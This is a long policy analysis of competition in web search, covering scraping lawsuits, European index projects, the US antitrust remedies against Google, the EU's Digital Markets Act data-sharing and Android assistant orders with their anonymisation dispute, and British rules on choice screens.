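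Reddit has done better with a similar case. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in New York, alleging that they used Google's results to obtain Reddit posts without a licence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of the Section 1201 claims proceed against both SerpApi and Perplexity. The court found it plausible that some excerpts in Google's results are original enough for copyright. It also rejected the argument that SearchGuard cannot control access if people can read the same results freely, comparing SearchGuard to a door that recognises a house's residents by face and opens only for them.

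The two courts reached different conclusions about the same licence. The New York court found that Reddit had plausibly authorised Google to protect its content, because Reddit described specific restrictions in their agreement. The California court was not persuaded by Google's account of its permission. Both were deciding whether a complaint contained enough detail for the case to continue, so neither decision settles what SerpApi or Perplexity did. For now, content owners are the larger threat to a company that uses scraped results.

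Google also uses technical measures to protect its results from scraping. In September 2025 it removed a setting that returned 100 results per request, so scrapers had to make ten requests to get the same number. The marketing-software company Semrush reported a tenfold increase in costs. When another company, DataForSEO, found a way to cut its costs by 80%, Google blocked it within five days.

If scraping remains possible, new services can start cheaply, but many of them will depend on Google's index. If Google and the courts stop it, some of those services may close, while others will have a stronger reason to pay Brave or Exa or to build their own index. A US court has ordered Google to sell results to qualified competitors, which would make access legal and more reliable but would not create another index.

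### Two European indexes

Qwant, a French search engine, and Ecosia, a German one, had relied heavily on Bing. In November 2024 they announced a jointly owned company, European Search Perspective, to build their own index, beginning with French and German. The index began supplying some of their results in France in 2025, and the company also sells access to it under the name Staan. Starting with two languages leaves fewer pages to crawl and lets the owners concentrate on countries where they already have users.

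The Open Web Index is a public project of OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of 14 European research institutions and other partners. The group, which received €8.5 million from the European Union, began work in 2022 and opened a pilot version of the index in June 2025. It crawls pages in many languages and makes the index available to researchers and developers, who can build search services on it. The project does not aim to be a consumer search engine.

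The EU's grant is about as much as Perplexity spent on its index and a tiny fraction of what Kagi estimates Bing has cost. It can pay for research and a useful shared collection of pages, but not for years of crawling on Google's scale. A shared index would spare each new service the cost of fetching the same pages, though each would still need its own ranking system. The project would also face the same blocked sites and expensive licences as anyone else who crawls the web.

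Kagi would like governments to go further and fund a free search service without advertisements, as they fund public libraries, but it does not expect one soon. Commercial suppliers remain important even to companies building alternatives. Ecosia, for example, owns half of European Search Perspective but pays Exa for the search results behind its AI summaries.

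## Will the American antitrust orders open the market?

American court orders limit Google's contracts for default positions and require it to share search data and results with competitors. By late 2026 the contract limits were in force, but the parties were still arguing over how the sharing should work. Google has appealed against the finding that it broke the law, and the government has appealed against the decision to let Google keep paying for default positions.

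### The 2024 finding

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and more states followed that December. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. A company can legally hold a monopoly, but protecting it with contracts that shut out competitors can be illegal. He found that Google had used such contracts to protect two monopolies, one in general search and the other in the text advertisements that look like search results.

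Mehta considered three kinds of contract. Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed to make Google their default search engine. Makers of Android phones signed licences that bundled Google's search app and Chrome with apps such as YouTube and Maps. Mehta found these licences exclusive in practice. Phone makers and mobile carriers also signed agreements that gave them a share of Google's advertising revenue and made the exclusivity formal.

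These contracts brought Google far more queries than any rival received. In a later opinion on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia described a cycle much like the one in the theory of tipping, except that illegal contracts helped sustain it. Google faced little competition for the contracts, because partners usually renewed them without seriously considering another search engine.

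### One-year contracts for separate defaults

Mehta chose his remedies in September 2025, and *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) set their terms that December. Google may still pay to be a default, but each contract must end within a year. It cannot make payment for one default position depend on getting another, even on the same device. Google cannot refuse to license its Play Store or Maps to a phone maker that declines to install Google Search, Chrome or Gemini. It also cannot pay phone makers or carriers to leave out a rival's search engine, browser or chatbot.

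Separating the defaults could matter a good deal to a small search company. Apple had agreed not to choose a different default for Safari's private browsing mode. Suppose Google pays Apple $20 billion a year and private browsing accounts for 2% of Safari's searches (an invented figure). If Apple had given that mode to DuckDuckGo, it would have broken the contract and put the whole $20 billion at risk. Now it would give up about $400 million. The one-year limit applies only to Google, so DuckDuckGo could also offer Apple a longer contract.

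Google had asked for multi-year contracts that partners could leave each year without penalty. Mehta thought a fixed end date would give rivals regular notice of when to bid. He also doubted that a right to leave would change much, because partners had always had a choice in theory, but Google "held all the cards" in practice.

Regular auctions help only companies that can afford to bid. Kshirsagar expects the bidders to be Google, Microsoft and possibly Meta or Amazon. OpenAI probably belongs on that list now, but Perplexity would struggle to pay even $400 million.

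The contract rules do not cover Google's own browser, Chrome, so Google can keep making its search engine the default there. Mehta refused to ban this because the government had never argued that it was illegal. He also exempted laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, since Chrome is a necessary part of them.

### What data rivals would receive

Google must also share two kinds of data at marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more copy. The first describes its web index. For each page, a rival would receive an identification number, the address, a note of any duplicates, a spam score, a label for the type of device, and the dates when Google first saw and last crawled the page. The rival would not get the page's text or Google's ranking of it.

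Such a list could lead a crawler to obscure pages it would otherwise miss and help it avoid spam. The rival would still have to fetch the pages, and their owners could still block it. Tech Policy Press notes that a smaller set of good websites may be enough for grounding AI answers, so an AI search service may gain less from the list than a conventional engine would.

The second kind of data comes from American users. Google must share the records behind Glue, a statistical model of how people interact with results pages, and RankEmbed, a ranking model that learns from past searches. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. Mehta refused to make it share advertising data because the government had not shown how doing so would increase competition.

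Google must provide the user data at least twice, and the court will decide the exact number. Between deliveries, rivals would lack the continuous feedback that Kshirsagar emphasises. This gap matters more for news, prices and new products than for settled facts. A snapshot could show a rival which page people preferred when they asked about ground ivy, and that page might remain the best one for years, but the snapshot would contain nothing about a weedkiller that went on sale a month later. More frequent deliveries, which Mehta could still order, would reduce the problem.

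Privacy protection could remove much of the data that small engines need most. Rare queries are hard to answer without past clicks, but they are also more likely to identify someone, for example by combining a name with an illness. One possible safeguard is to leave out queries that few people have typed. If Google's searches followed the pattern in the Bing records described earlier, leaving out queries typed fewer than 100 times would remove about 39% of searches. The actual share would probably be smaller because Google receives each query more often.

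Tech Policy Press doubts that the user data will be useful or arrive in time. Mehta acknowledged that it would be hard to anonymise such large datasets while keeping them useful. Even after the government has chosen the safeguards, Google has up to six months to put them in place. The simulation discussed earlier suggests that the data would bring Microsoft few extra users, if any.

### Renting Google's results for five years

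Since a new search engine needs years to build a good index, Mehta also ordered Google to syndicate its results. A licence would last five years from the day a rival signs it. It would cover Google's ranked web results and spelling corrections, along with the maps, images, videos and information panels that Google already supplies to other customers. The rival would choose which queries to send.

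Google usually requires such customers to display a "Powered by Google" badge and forbids them to reorder the results. Google wanted to keep its usual restrictions, but the government warned that this would produce "a world of Google clones". Mehta limited Google to the least restrictive terms in any of its current contracts.

In the first year, a rival could send Google at most 40% of its American queries, so a company without its own index would need another source for the rest. The limit would then fall, at a rate the court has yet to set, so that rivals have to develop their own search engines. DuckDuckGo could use Google for the queries that Bing answers badly. If OpenAI met its target of answering 80% of queries from its own index, the remaining 20% would be well within the first-year limit.

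The licence may be less useful to AI services than the limit suggests. Google only has to answer queries from human users, and the judgment excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. If the searches that a language model writes for itself count as synthetic, ChatGPT and Perplexity could use the licence for little of what they do. Mehta probably did not intend this, since he cited OpenAI's wish to present results in a new way as a reason to loosen Google's restrictions. He agreed with Google, though, that rivals should not train language models on the results.

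A qualifying rival would pay no more than Google's other syndication customers. Google objected that some of those customers get a discount because they also show its advertisements, which bring it revenue. Mehta thought a rival was unlikely to take the results without the advertisements, but Kagi, which shows no advertising, might want to.

Rivals can get Google's search advertisements under a similar five-year licence. Google and Microsoft are the only suppliers of general search text advertisements in the United States, so this would give a new search engine a second possible source of income. Google could use the data it collected while supplying these advertisements to improve its own advertising systems.

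Google (2025) argued that rivals should not be allowed to resell its data or use its results for other purposes. Mehta largely agreed. A rival cannot pass the results on to another search engine, and it needs permission from the court or a committee of experts to share or sell the datasets. He allowed this exception because a search company might reasonably want to form a joint venture with an AI company.

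### Qualified competitors and the technical committee

Only a "qualified competitor" can use these remedies. It must be an actual or potential provider of general search, search advertising or AI question answering in the United States. It must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. The government and the states decide who qualifies, and each company must reapply every year.

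The government called the annual renewal "red tape". Google feared that a company might qualify, receive valuable data and then drop its plans to compete. Mehta sided with Google because an audit might discover such abuse only after the damage was done. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble renewing.

A five-member technical committee helps the government enforce the judgment. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee, which can interview the company's staff, inspect documents and study its source code. The committee also recommends security standards and advises on who qualifies.

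Google can challenge the committee's recommendations in court. The parties promised to bring only their most important disagreements to Mehta, but he was "skeptical". The judgment lasts six years from February 3, 2026, unless the court extends it or ends it early. A licence signed near the end would outlast the judgment, because Mehta did not want Google to gain by drawing out negotiations.

### The dispute over default payments

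Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal restrictions. He also declined to require choice screens, which make users pick a search engine, or to ban payments for default positions. The payments are now the main subject of the government's appeal.

Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google was in effect paying phone makers and carriers not to do business with its competitors. He thinks a court that finds such payments illegal should take away the means of making them. He also expects that companies as rich as Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without the money. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government.

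In a related argument, the states told the appeals court that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google's illegal contracts increased its income, so it enters each new auction with money it might not have earned in a fair market. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* likewise concludes that the remedies leave the central conduct in the case largely untouched.

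Mehta worried that a ban on the payments would hurt the companies that receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that these companies would have to choose between keeping Google as the default without payment and accepting a less lucrative offer from another search engine. Mehta thought the lost income could reduce investment, weaken small browser companies and raise the price of phones. He also hoped AI companies would have enough money to compete for defaults.

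A ban on payments might fail. Suppose Google pays Apple $20 billion a year and the best rival offer is $5 billion. If Google could no longer pay, Apple might take the $5 billion, and the rival would gain a huge number of users. But if Apple thought its customers would strongly object, it might keep Google as the default unpaid, and Google would save $20 billion a year without losing any searches. Eddy Cue's testimony for Apple suggests that this second outcome is a real danger if the rival is a conventional search engine, but less so if it is an AI company.

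Vaheesan's point about rich companies is convincing for Apple and Samsung but not for Mozilla, which depends heavily on Google's payments. A ban could exempt small browser companies, but Mehta declined to consider a partial ban because he lacked evidence about its effects. He also said he rejected the full ban only "for now".

Some outside experts did not think the judge was too lenient. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) calls the decision "careful, detailed, and thoughtful" and agrees that he was right not to break up Google. Its one reservation is about the scope of the ban on Google's illegal conduct.

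### Google's case

Google denies that it broke the law. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) writes for the company that people use Google because they want to, and cites testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose Google for its quality. According to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google's appeal rests on the principle that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Google also claims that its default agreements resulted from such competition and did not illegally exclude anyone, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*.

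There is good evidence that people prefer Google, including the experiment in which nearly all Google users kept it when they had to choose. But their preference may come partly from never having tried a rival, and Google's quality came partly from data that the contracts brought in. A better product easily explains why Apple would make Google its main default, but it explains less easily why Google needed a promise about private browsing. The appeals court has to decide whether such terms went beyond winning customers and unlawfully shut out competitors. If it rejects Mehta's finding altogether, the remedies will lose their legal basis.

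Google also objects to sharing data and results, which Mulholland argues would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. The second concern has some historical support, since Yahoo stopped crawling the web after it arranged to use Bing's results. Mehta set a limit on syndication that falls over time to keep this from happening again. He also refused to make Google supply its results at marginal cost, because such low prices could harm other suppliers and discourage new ones.

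The privacy objection is harder to answer. Mehta accepts that the user data will probably contain highly sensitive information even after Google applies the safeguards. If a rival leaked it, or if Google won its appeal after handing it over, no court could fully undo the disclosure.

### The position in December 2026

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and syndication orders. It did not ask him to suspend the contract limits, which took effect on February 3. According to PYMNTS, the company told the court it would do "everything short of turning over its data or providing syndicated results and ads". Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on the day the judgment took effect.

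On May 7 Mehta refused the suspension because rivals were still months away from receiving anything. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him as saying that the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the identity of the qualified competitors were "far from established". A template for the syndication licence had been due in early April under the judgment's timetable.

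The data-sharing and syndication orders are legally in force, but Google can ask for a stay again before they have any practical effect. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival receives data or results.

The two sides also disagree about what the orders require. In October, Google told Mehta that the government's demands were unreasonable and went beyond his decision, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

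The appeals are pending before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In July the government asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn Mehta's decision to let Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides later asked the court to prioritize the case and hear arguments as soon as December 9.

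If the Justice Department gave notice on December 9, rivals could start receiving data or results on January 23, 2027, provided that everything else was ready and no court intervened. User data could take longer because of the six months allowed for privacy safeguards. A rival that first received that data in August 2027 would have about four and a half years left under the judgment. Delay matters less for syndication, because each five-year licence starts only when a rival signs it.

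## Will European rules on data and defaults open the market?

The European Union can make Google help its rivals without first proving that it broke the law. The EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA) places ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the European Commission. Google is the only gatekeeper in search. Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of the act has required Google to give rival search engines "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising any personal data.

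Google's first data-sharing offer attracted almost no customers, so in July 2026 the Commission specified what the company must share from January 2027. On the same day, it ordered Google to open Android phones to rival AI assistants from July 2027. Google has challenged both orders in court.

### A dataset with one customer

Google began selling search data in Europe the day before its duty to share the data took effect. Each row of the data gave a query, a country, a result, the result's average position over three months, and how often people saw and clicked it. To protect privacy, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed that exact text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld a result's figures unless at least five signed-in users had seen that result during the quarter.

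These filters removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries but only 30–40% of total search volume, according to figures from the Commission's full decision that PPC Land reported. The two percentages differ so much because a popular query counts once as a unique query, however many people type it. Francis and Dewes (2026), in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, estimate the losses at more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of volume. (Dewes works for DuckDuckGo, which wants the data.)

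The queries that remained were therefore mostly ones that rivals already see often. Over 13 months, between 80% and 90% of the distinct queries Google receives come from only one user each, so any rule that requires many people to type the same words will remove most distinct queries.

The data was also about four and a half months old on average when it arrived. One quarter's full dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Only one company took a licence, and it bought just a sample.

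### What Google must now share

The Commission spent two years trying to persuade Google to improve this offer, then opened formal proceedings in January 2026. The main principle of the resulting order is that Google must share the data it collects to improve its own search engine, except where anonymisation prevents this. The order imposes no fine and does not find that Google broke the law.

In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines describes a search that shows why such detail is useful. He typed "grand prix" and left the results without clicking. He then typed "grand prix attack", spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page, and ended with a video. A search engine could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want a chess opening, and that the Reddit page may be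 more useful than the one above it.

Google's old dataset included none of this sequence. Under the order, a rival would receive a separate record for each search, with the results, their positions, the order of clicks and the time before the user came back. Google would replace the exact times with ranges. It would also link the two searches, because "grand prix attack" contains the whole earlier query. The order allows Google to link at most three queries in this way.

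Google must include searches that produce AI Overviews and the first query of each AI Mode session in the data it shares. The Commission considers Gemini another way to access Google Search but has postponed deciding how Google should share Gemini's data. For now, the shared data excludes this growing service, whose users ask the same kinds of questions as users of rival chatbots.

Rivals will see where each advertisement appeared and how people behaved around it, but not the address it led to. The Commission gives the example of "odm", an abbreviation that can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. If 70% of users clicked an advertisement about hockey, 10% an ordinary hockey link and 20% a link about manufacturers, a rival that saw only the ordinary clicks would think manufacturers were twice as popular as hockey. With the new data, it would know that most people clicked an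 advertisement, but not that the advertisement was about hockey. Desfontaines says the final rules exclude sponsored results altogether, but the fuller account in PPC Land says they exclude only the addresses.

| | Google's first dataset | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Totals for each query and result | A record for each search |
| Location | Country | Usually a region of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
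| Delivery | Every quarter | Every day |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |
| Price | €1.50–9 per 1,000 queries | Google's extra costs plus a capped return |

The American judgment guarantees only two deliveries of user data, so Europe's daily supply better answers Kshirsagar's objection that rivals would be learning from old snapshots. Because the data is a week old, it still misses breaking news, but it would cover a weedkiller that went on sale last month. However, the European order does not give rivals a list of the pages in Google's index or a right to rent Google's results.

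### Two queries and two filters

The query "capital of Switzerland" easily passes both the old filter and the new one because thousands of people type it and its words identify nobody. But the record is of almost no use to rivals, who can already answer the question.

Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal commentary on the Commission's April draft, gives the rarer query "best climbing gym Vienna 2026" as an example. If 12 signed-in users typed those exact words in 13 months, Google's old filter would remove the query because fewer than 30 users had typed it, and rivals would not learn which gym's page people preferred.

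Under the new rules, Google checks the parts of a query separately. Its software first looks for names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, then splits the remaining text into words. Each part must have appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in European users over 13 months. "Best", "climbing", "gym", "Vienna" and "2026" should all pass, even though few people have typed them together.

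The query must also be shorter than a limit that Google calculates for each language so that about 95% of unique queries fall below it. For English the limit is between 50 and 75 characters, and the climbing query has 29. Finally, at least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If too few people in Vienna searched in English on a tablet, Google would give the location only as Austria. If the Austrian group were also too small, Google would remove the record.

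If the person had added the surname of a little-known climbing instructor, the record would probably have disappeared. Desfontaines concedes that an unusual spelling mistake could have the same effect. But PPC Land reports that the check on rare words and names removes only 10–20% of unique queries, while the old rule removed at least 90%.

The length limit may be a bigger problem for chatbots. People write longer queries in AI Mode than in conventional search, so a larger share of AI Mode queries should exceed the limit. Rival chatbots would then receive the least data on the long, conversational questions that their own users tend to ask.

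In May 2026 Google proposed keeping rare queries by replacing each one with a similar query that at least 30 people had typed. The Commission objected that this could change a query's meaning. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would have kept their original wording over 13 months.

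Francis and Dewes had suggested a method closer to the final order. It also checks individual words and requires groups of 1,000 users. They tested it on DuckDuckGo's queries and estimated that it would remove about 2% of searches at Google's volume. The Commission's method removes more, but that need not mean their estimate was wrong, because the two methods use different personal-data detectors and limits, and only the Commission's cuts queries for being long.

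### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Google had refused to sell the data to AI chatbots, arguing that they were virtual assistants, not search engines. It said that people use them for other purposes and that they cannot handle navigational queries such as "facebook.com". In April 2026 it sent the Commission a paper arguing that Article 6(11) did not require it to support grounding for generative AI.

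The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from an earlier EU regulation. A search engine must let people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites on any subject. The query may take any form, including speech or a picture. The results may also take any form, so they need not be a page of ranked links.

The Commission found that a chatbot with web search fits this definition. It distinguished the language model, which writes the answer, from the search component, which crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks web pages much as a conventional engine does. For navigational queries, chatbots can supply links, and a user can instruct one to return a site's main link whenever the query is only a name.

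This argument is strong for a company such as OpenAI, which is building its own index. It is less obvious for a chatbot that sends every query to another company's search engine. But many conventional search services also rent their results, and the order covers any search engine "even if" it is part of a broader service. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* mostly supports the measures but criticises the Commission for not explaining the comparison with conventional engines more fully. It was published before the Commission's full reasoning, which addresses Google's objections in detail.

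The same question has come up under the Digital Services Act, which regulates risks from large online services. The Commission put ChatGPT in the Act's category for very large search engines on August 31, 2026, PPC Land reported. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU.

The order would help conventional search companies, which have had little success against Google for twenty years. If chatbots also qualify, it could help OpenAI, which has far more users than most of those companies and may be better able to use the data. The result could then be a stronger second company rather than many new competitors.

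### Who qualifies, and on what terms

An applicant must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, its guide to the order, says these conditions should mean that only genuine search companies that can protect sensitive data get access.

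They also mean that a start-up cannot use the data to build the engine it needs to attract its first users. Google wanted a higher threshold. The Commission refused, but acknowledged that some genuine newcomers would not qualify. It suggested that these companies might benefit indirectly if larger recipients used the data to improve the results they syndicate, but the small companies would still depend on another company's engine.

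Google may reject applicants that are under EU sanctions or whose control by a foreign state creates serious security risks. Wolters Kluwer considers it wholly inappropriate for Google to judge foreign control, because governments normally make such assessments, using intelligence that a private company lacks. Google also has an obvious interest in keeping out a strong rival.

Recipients can use the data to decide what to crawl, to interpret queries and to improve rankings. A chatbot company can use it to train the system that finds pages, but not the general-purpose model that writes the answers. Before releasing any model trained on the data, it must check that the model does not reproduce records that could expose a user. No recipient may use the data for advertising or simply copy Google's results from it.

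Each recipient must keep the data separate from its other records and delete it after 13 months. An independent auditor has to approve the arrangements before the first delivery, check them again within six months, and then check them every year. These requirements are reasonable for such sensitive data, but the cost will be hardest on small companies.

The price covers what Google spends on preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital. Google had argued for a price that reflected the data's value, which it estimated at widely varying amounts, the highest between $20 billion and $25 billion. The Commission lets Google charge an additional margin to very large buyers, such as those with a market value of at least €75 billion, which include Microsoft. Small and medium-sized companies never pay this margin.

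All recipients pay an equal share of the common costs, however. If preparing the system cost a hypothetical €10 million and Google expected ten recipients, each would pay €1 million. If it expected two, each would pay €5 million, whether the recipient was Microsoft or a company with a few dozen employees. Google's old prices were high, but they rose with revenue.

### Could someone identify the searchers?

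*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Google's Nick Fox said that people tell search engines things they would not tell their doctors. Fox also warned that data outside Google's data centres would be easier to steal.

The best-known precedent dates from 2006, when the internet company AOL released search logs with numbers in place of users' names. Because each person's queries carried the same number, journalists could combine one woman's searches about numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper and a family name, and work out who she was. The Commission's rules break up such search histories, except for chains of up to three related queries.

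Google and the Commission disagree about whose data needs anonymising. If Alice searches for Bob's full name and finds Camille's website, the Commission wants to hide only the fact that Alice made the search. Bob's name and Camille's website can stay, although whoever receives the data must treat them as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Google's earlier method tried to remove personal data about all three people, which is one reason it discarded so much data.

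They also disagree about whether contracts can help make the data anonymous. Google says the data must be anonymous before it leaves the company, and that a promise not to identify people cannot make it so. The Commission relies on both technical changes and contractual limits. Its filters should leave only a low risk that people can be identified, and the audits, separate computers and ban on re-identification should make that risk insignificant.

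Wolters Kluwer argues that the DMA cannot have a weaker anonymisation standard than the GDPR and is unsure whether the order meets the GDPR standard. It notes that a combination of common words can still be unique worldwide. But a unique query does not necessarily reveal its author. Francis and Dewes give the example of a question about whether two cereal companies use genetically modified ingredients. Millions of people could have typed those exact words, even if only one did.

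Google's most striking evidence is its claim that its security researchers identified individual users in under two hours, using a week of Irish searches and the Commission's draft rules of April 2026, not the final ones. The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* was among the reports that publicized the claim.

The Commission replied that the whole exercise lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power. It also said that Google had ignored the contractual protections and picked out the most revealing records. In the Commission's view, the risk would be too high if an attacker could do any of the following with reasonable success:

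- choose a particular person and find some of their searches
- choose a random search and identify who made it
- identify large numbers of people by fairly simple methods

According to the Commission, Google's examples demonstrated none of these. For example, Google found about 2,400 queries containing both a name and an exact address in a week of searches from the whole European Economic Area. The Commission took this as evidence that such queries were extremely rare, and some of the addresses may have been doctors' offices or other businesses. Google also counted the queries without applying the check on rare names and addresses, which would have removed some of the queries.

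The Commission's own experts tried to work out which separate queries came from the same user. For queries on loosely related topics in a group of 1,000, their chance of a correct match was as low as 10%, and for unrelated queries they did little better than guessing. Very similar queries were easier to match, with a success rate of about 50% in groups of 5,000, which the experts' report gave as 20% in an error that Google noticed. But linking several searches about the same climbing gym reveals less than linking a search for a climbing gym to searches for an illness and a surname.

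People outside Google also criticised the draft. TechRadar reported that the independent security researcher Lukasz Olejnik considered it one of Europe's biggest risks of the year, and that an executive at Brave also thought it failed to protect users. Brave runs a search engine that could apply for the data, so it has little reason to defend Google's monopoly.

The Commission made the final rules much stricter. It raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, replaced small map areas with large regions, and removed exact times and measurements of the user's screen. By its count, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to advise on the case, puts the figure at 25,000 and acknowledges that some of Google's tests had revealed too high a risk and led to changes. Google's warning was therefore useful, but its two-hour claim is little evidence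 of how many people an attacker could identify under the final rules.

Companies on both sides had given money to participants in the public debate. Google contacted more than 60 organisations and experts during the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. DuckDuckGo had donated to Tech Policy Press, which published Francis and Dewes' proposal.

### Google's reporting and its appeal

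Because the price covers little more than costs, Google gains almost nothing by selling the data and could lose a lot if the data helps a rival. Wolters Kluwer contrasts this with patent licensing, where the owner earns more by signing up more customers and the main danger is overcharging. With Google's data, the danger is that Google will deliver it late or remove more of it than necessary.

*Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a related complaint that DuckDuckGo's Aurélien Mähl made in October 2026. He said that recipients of the data face strict audits, while no outside auditor checks the figures Google supplies about its costs and filters. For example, Google chooses the software that detects personal data. If that software mistook many ordinary words for surnames, rivals would lose useful queries and would struggle to prove it without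 seeing the originals.

The order provides some protection. The detectors must be publicly available, Google must tell recipients every quarter how much each one removed, and the Commission may audit Google's costs. But the Commission has to use these powers. Google's response to an earlier request is not encouraging. It took more than three months to provide access to a week of Irish data, and the data contained inconsistencies.

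Under the timetable, Google had to finish the dataset by November 2026 and must set its prices by January 2027. A recipient should get access within ten days of signing a licence and accepting the price. Wolters Kluwer warns that a dispute over costs could delay access, because the order provides none in the meantime.

Google appealed to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, on September 29. According to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), it also asked the court to suspend the data order during the case, arguing that sharing risked serious harm to users' privacy. As in the American case, if shared data leaked, a later victory for Google could not undo the leak. But if the court suspended the order, rivals would fall further behind while Google kept learning from its users.

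If the data does arrive, it will probably help large and small companies differently. Rijo notes that Bing and DuckDuckGo already have the systems to use it, while Ecosia and Qwant would have to build them. But Bing may gain few users, since Google's data left Bing's American market share unchanged in the simulation. Cliqz's experiment suggests that a small engine could improve its answers to rare queries much more than Bing, if it can afford the audits and engineers.

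### Android and rival assistants

The order on Android concerns access to the phone's functions rather than to data. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Gemini can currently use functions of these phones that competing assistants can use only partly or not at all.

From July 2027 users will be able to call up an assistant other than Gemini with a spoken phrase like "Hey Google" and let it carry out tasks in other apps. It could book a taxi, suggest a reply to a message or answer a question about a place the user recently visited. This should reduce one of Gemini's advantages over apps such as Perplexity's.

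The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says the order covers 11 Android features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 and says rivals will need certification to use five of them, under a scheme that Google runs. Certification could stop a malicious assistant from reading people's messages, but it also lets Google decide which competitors get some of the most sensitive access.

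Google says that Android is already open to other services and that the order weakens vital security protections, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). If the order survives the appeal, it will remove technical obstacles for people who want a different assistant, but people who never open the settings will keep the one that came with the phone.

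### What choice screens have achieved

Choice screens are meant to overcome this inertia. Google has shown one for search on new Android phones in Europe since 2020, and the DMA now requires them more widely, including for browsers. The act limits the lists to the "main" providers, so a new search engine may qualify for Google's data before it qualifies to be listed.

The DMA has had little effect on search in Europe. PPC Land reported on an analysis that found the DMA had brought Firefox about 6 million EU users but left Google with roughly 90% of search. Firefox normally uses Google as its default, so people can change browser, as the rules intended, and still use the same search engine.

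Measures affecting Android defaults had larger effects in Russia and Turkey than in Europe. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo estimated that Google's market share fell by about one percentage point or less after Europe introduced its choice screen, but by ten or more after the measures in Russia and Turkey. The measures differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice screen.

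Differences between the available rivals probably explain much of the gap. Yandex was already well known in Russia, had its own index and handled the local language well. It was also the main alternative in Turkey. Most EU countries have no search engine of similar strength, and users have little reason to pick an unfamiliar name from a list. Familiarity also seemed to matter in the American experiment, where Google users rarely picked Bing when they simply had to choose but were much more likely to keep it after being paid to try it. European regulators have mostly relied on lists rather than trials.

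### Britain's separate rules

Britain has a system of advance designation similar to the EU's. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves without finding that it broke the law. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA, like the Commission, has left for later.

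In January 2026 the CMA proposed making choice screens a legal requirement on Android phones and adding them to Chrome, alongside rules on fair ranking and on publishers' control over their content. Adding Chrome would be important because the American judgment lets Google keep its own search engine as the default there. Judging by the European results, though, a screen would probably move few searches away from Google unless people already knew and liked an alternative.

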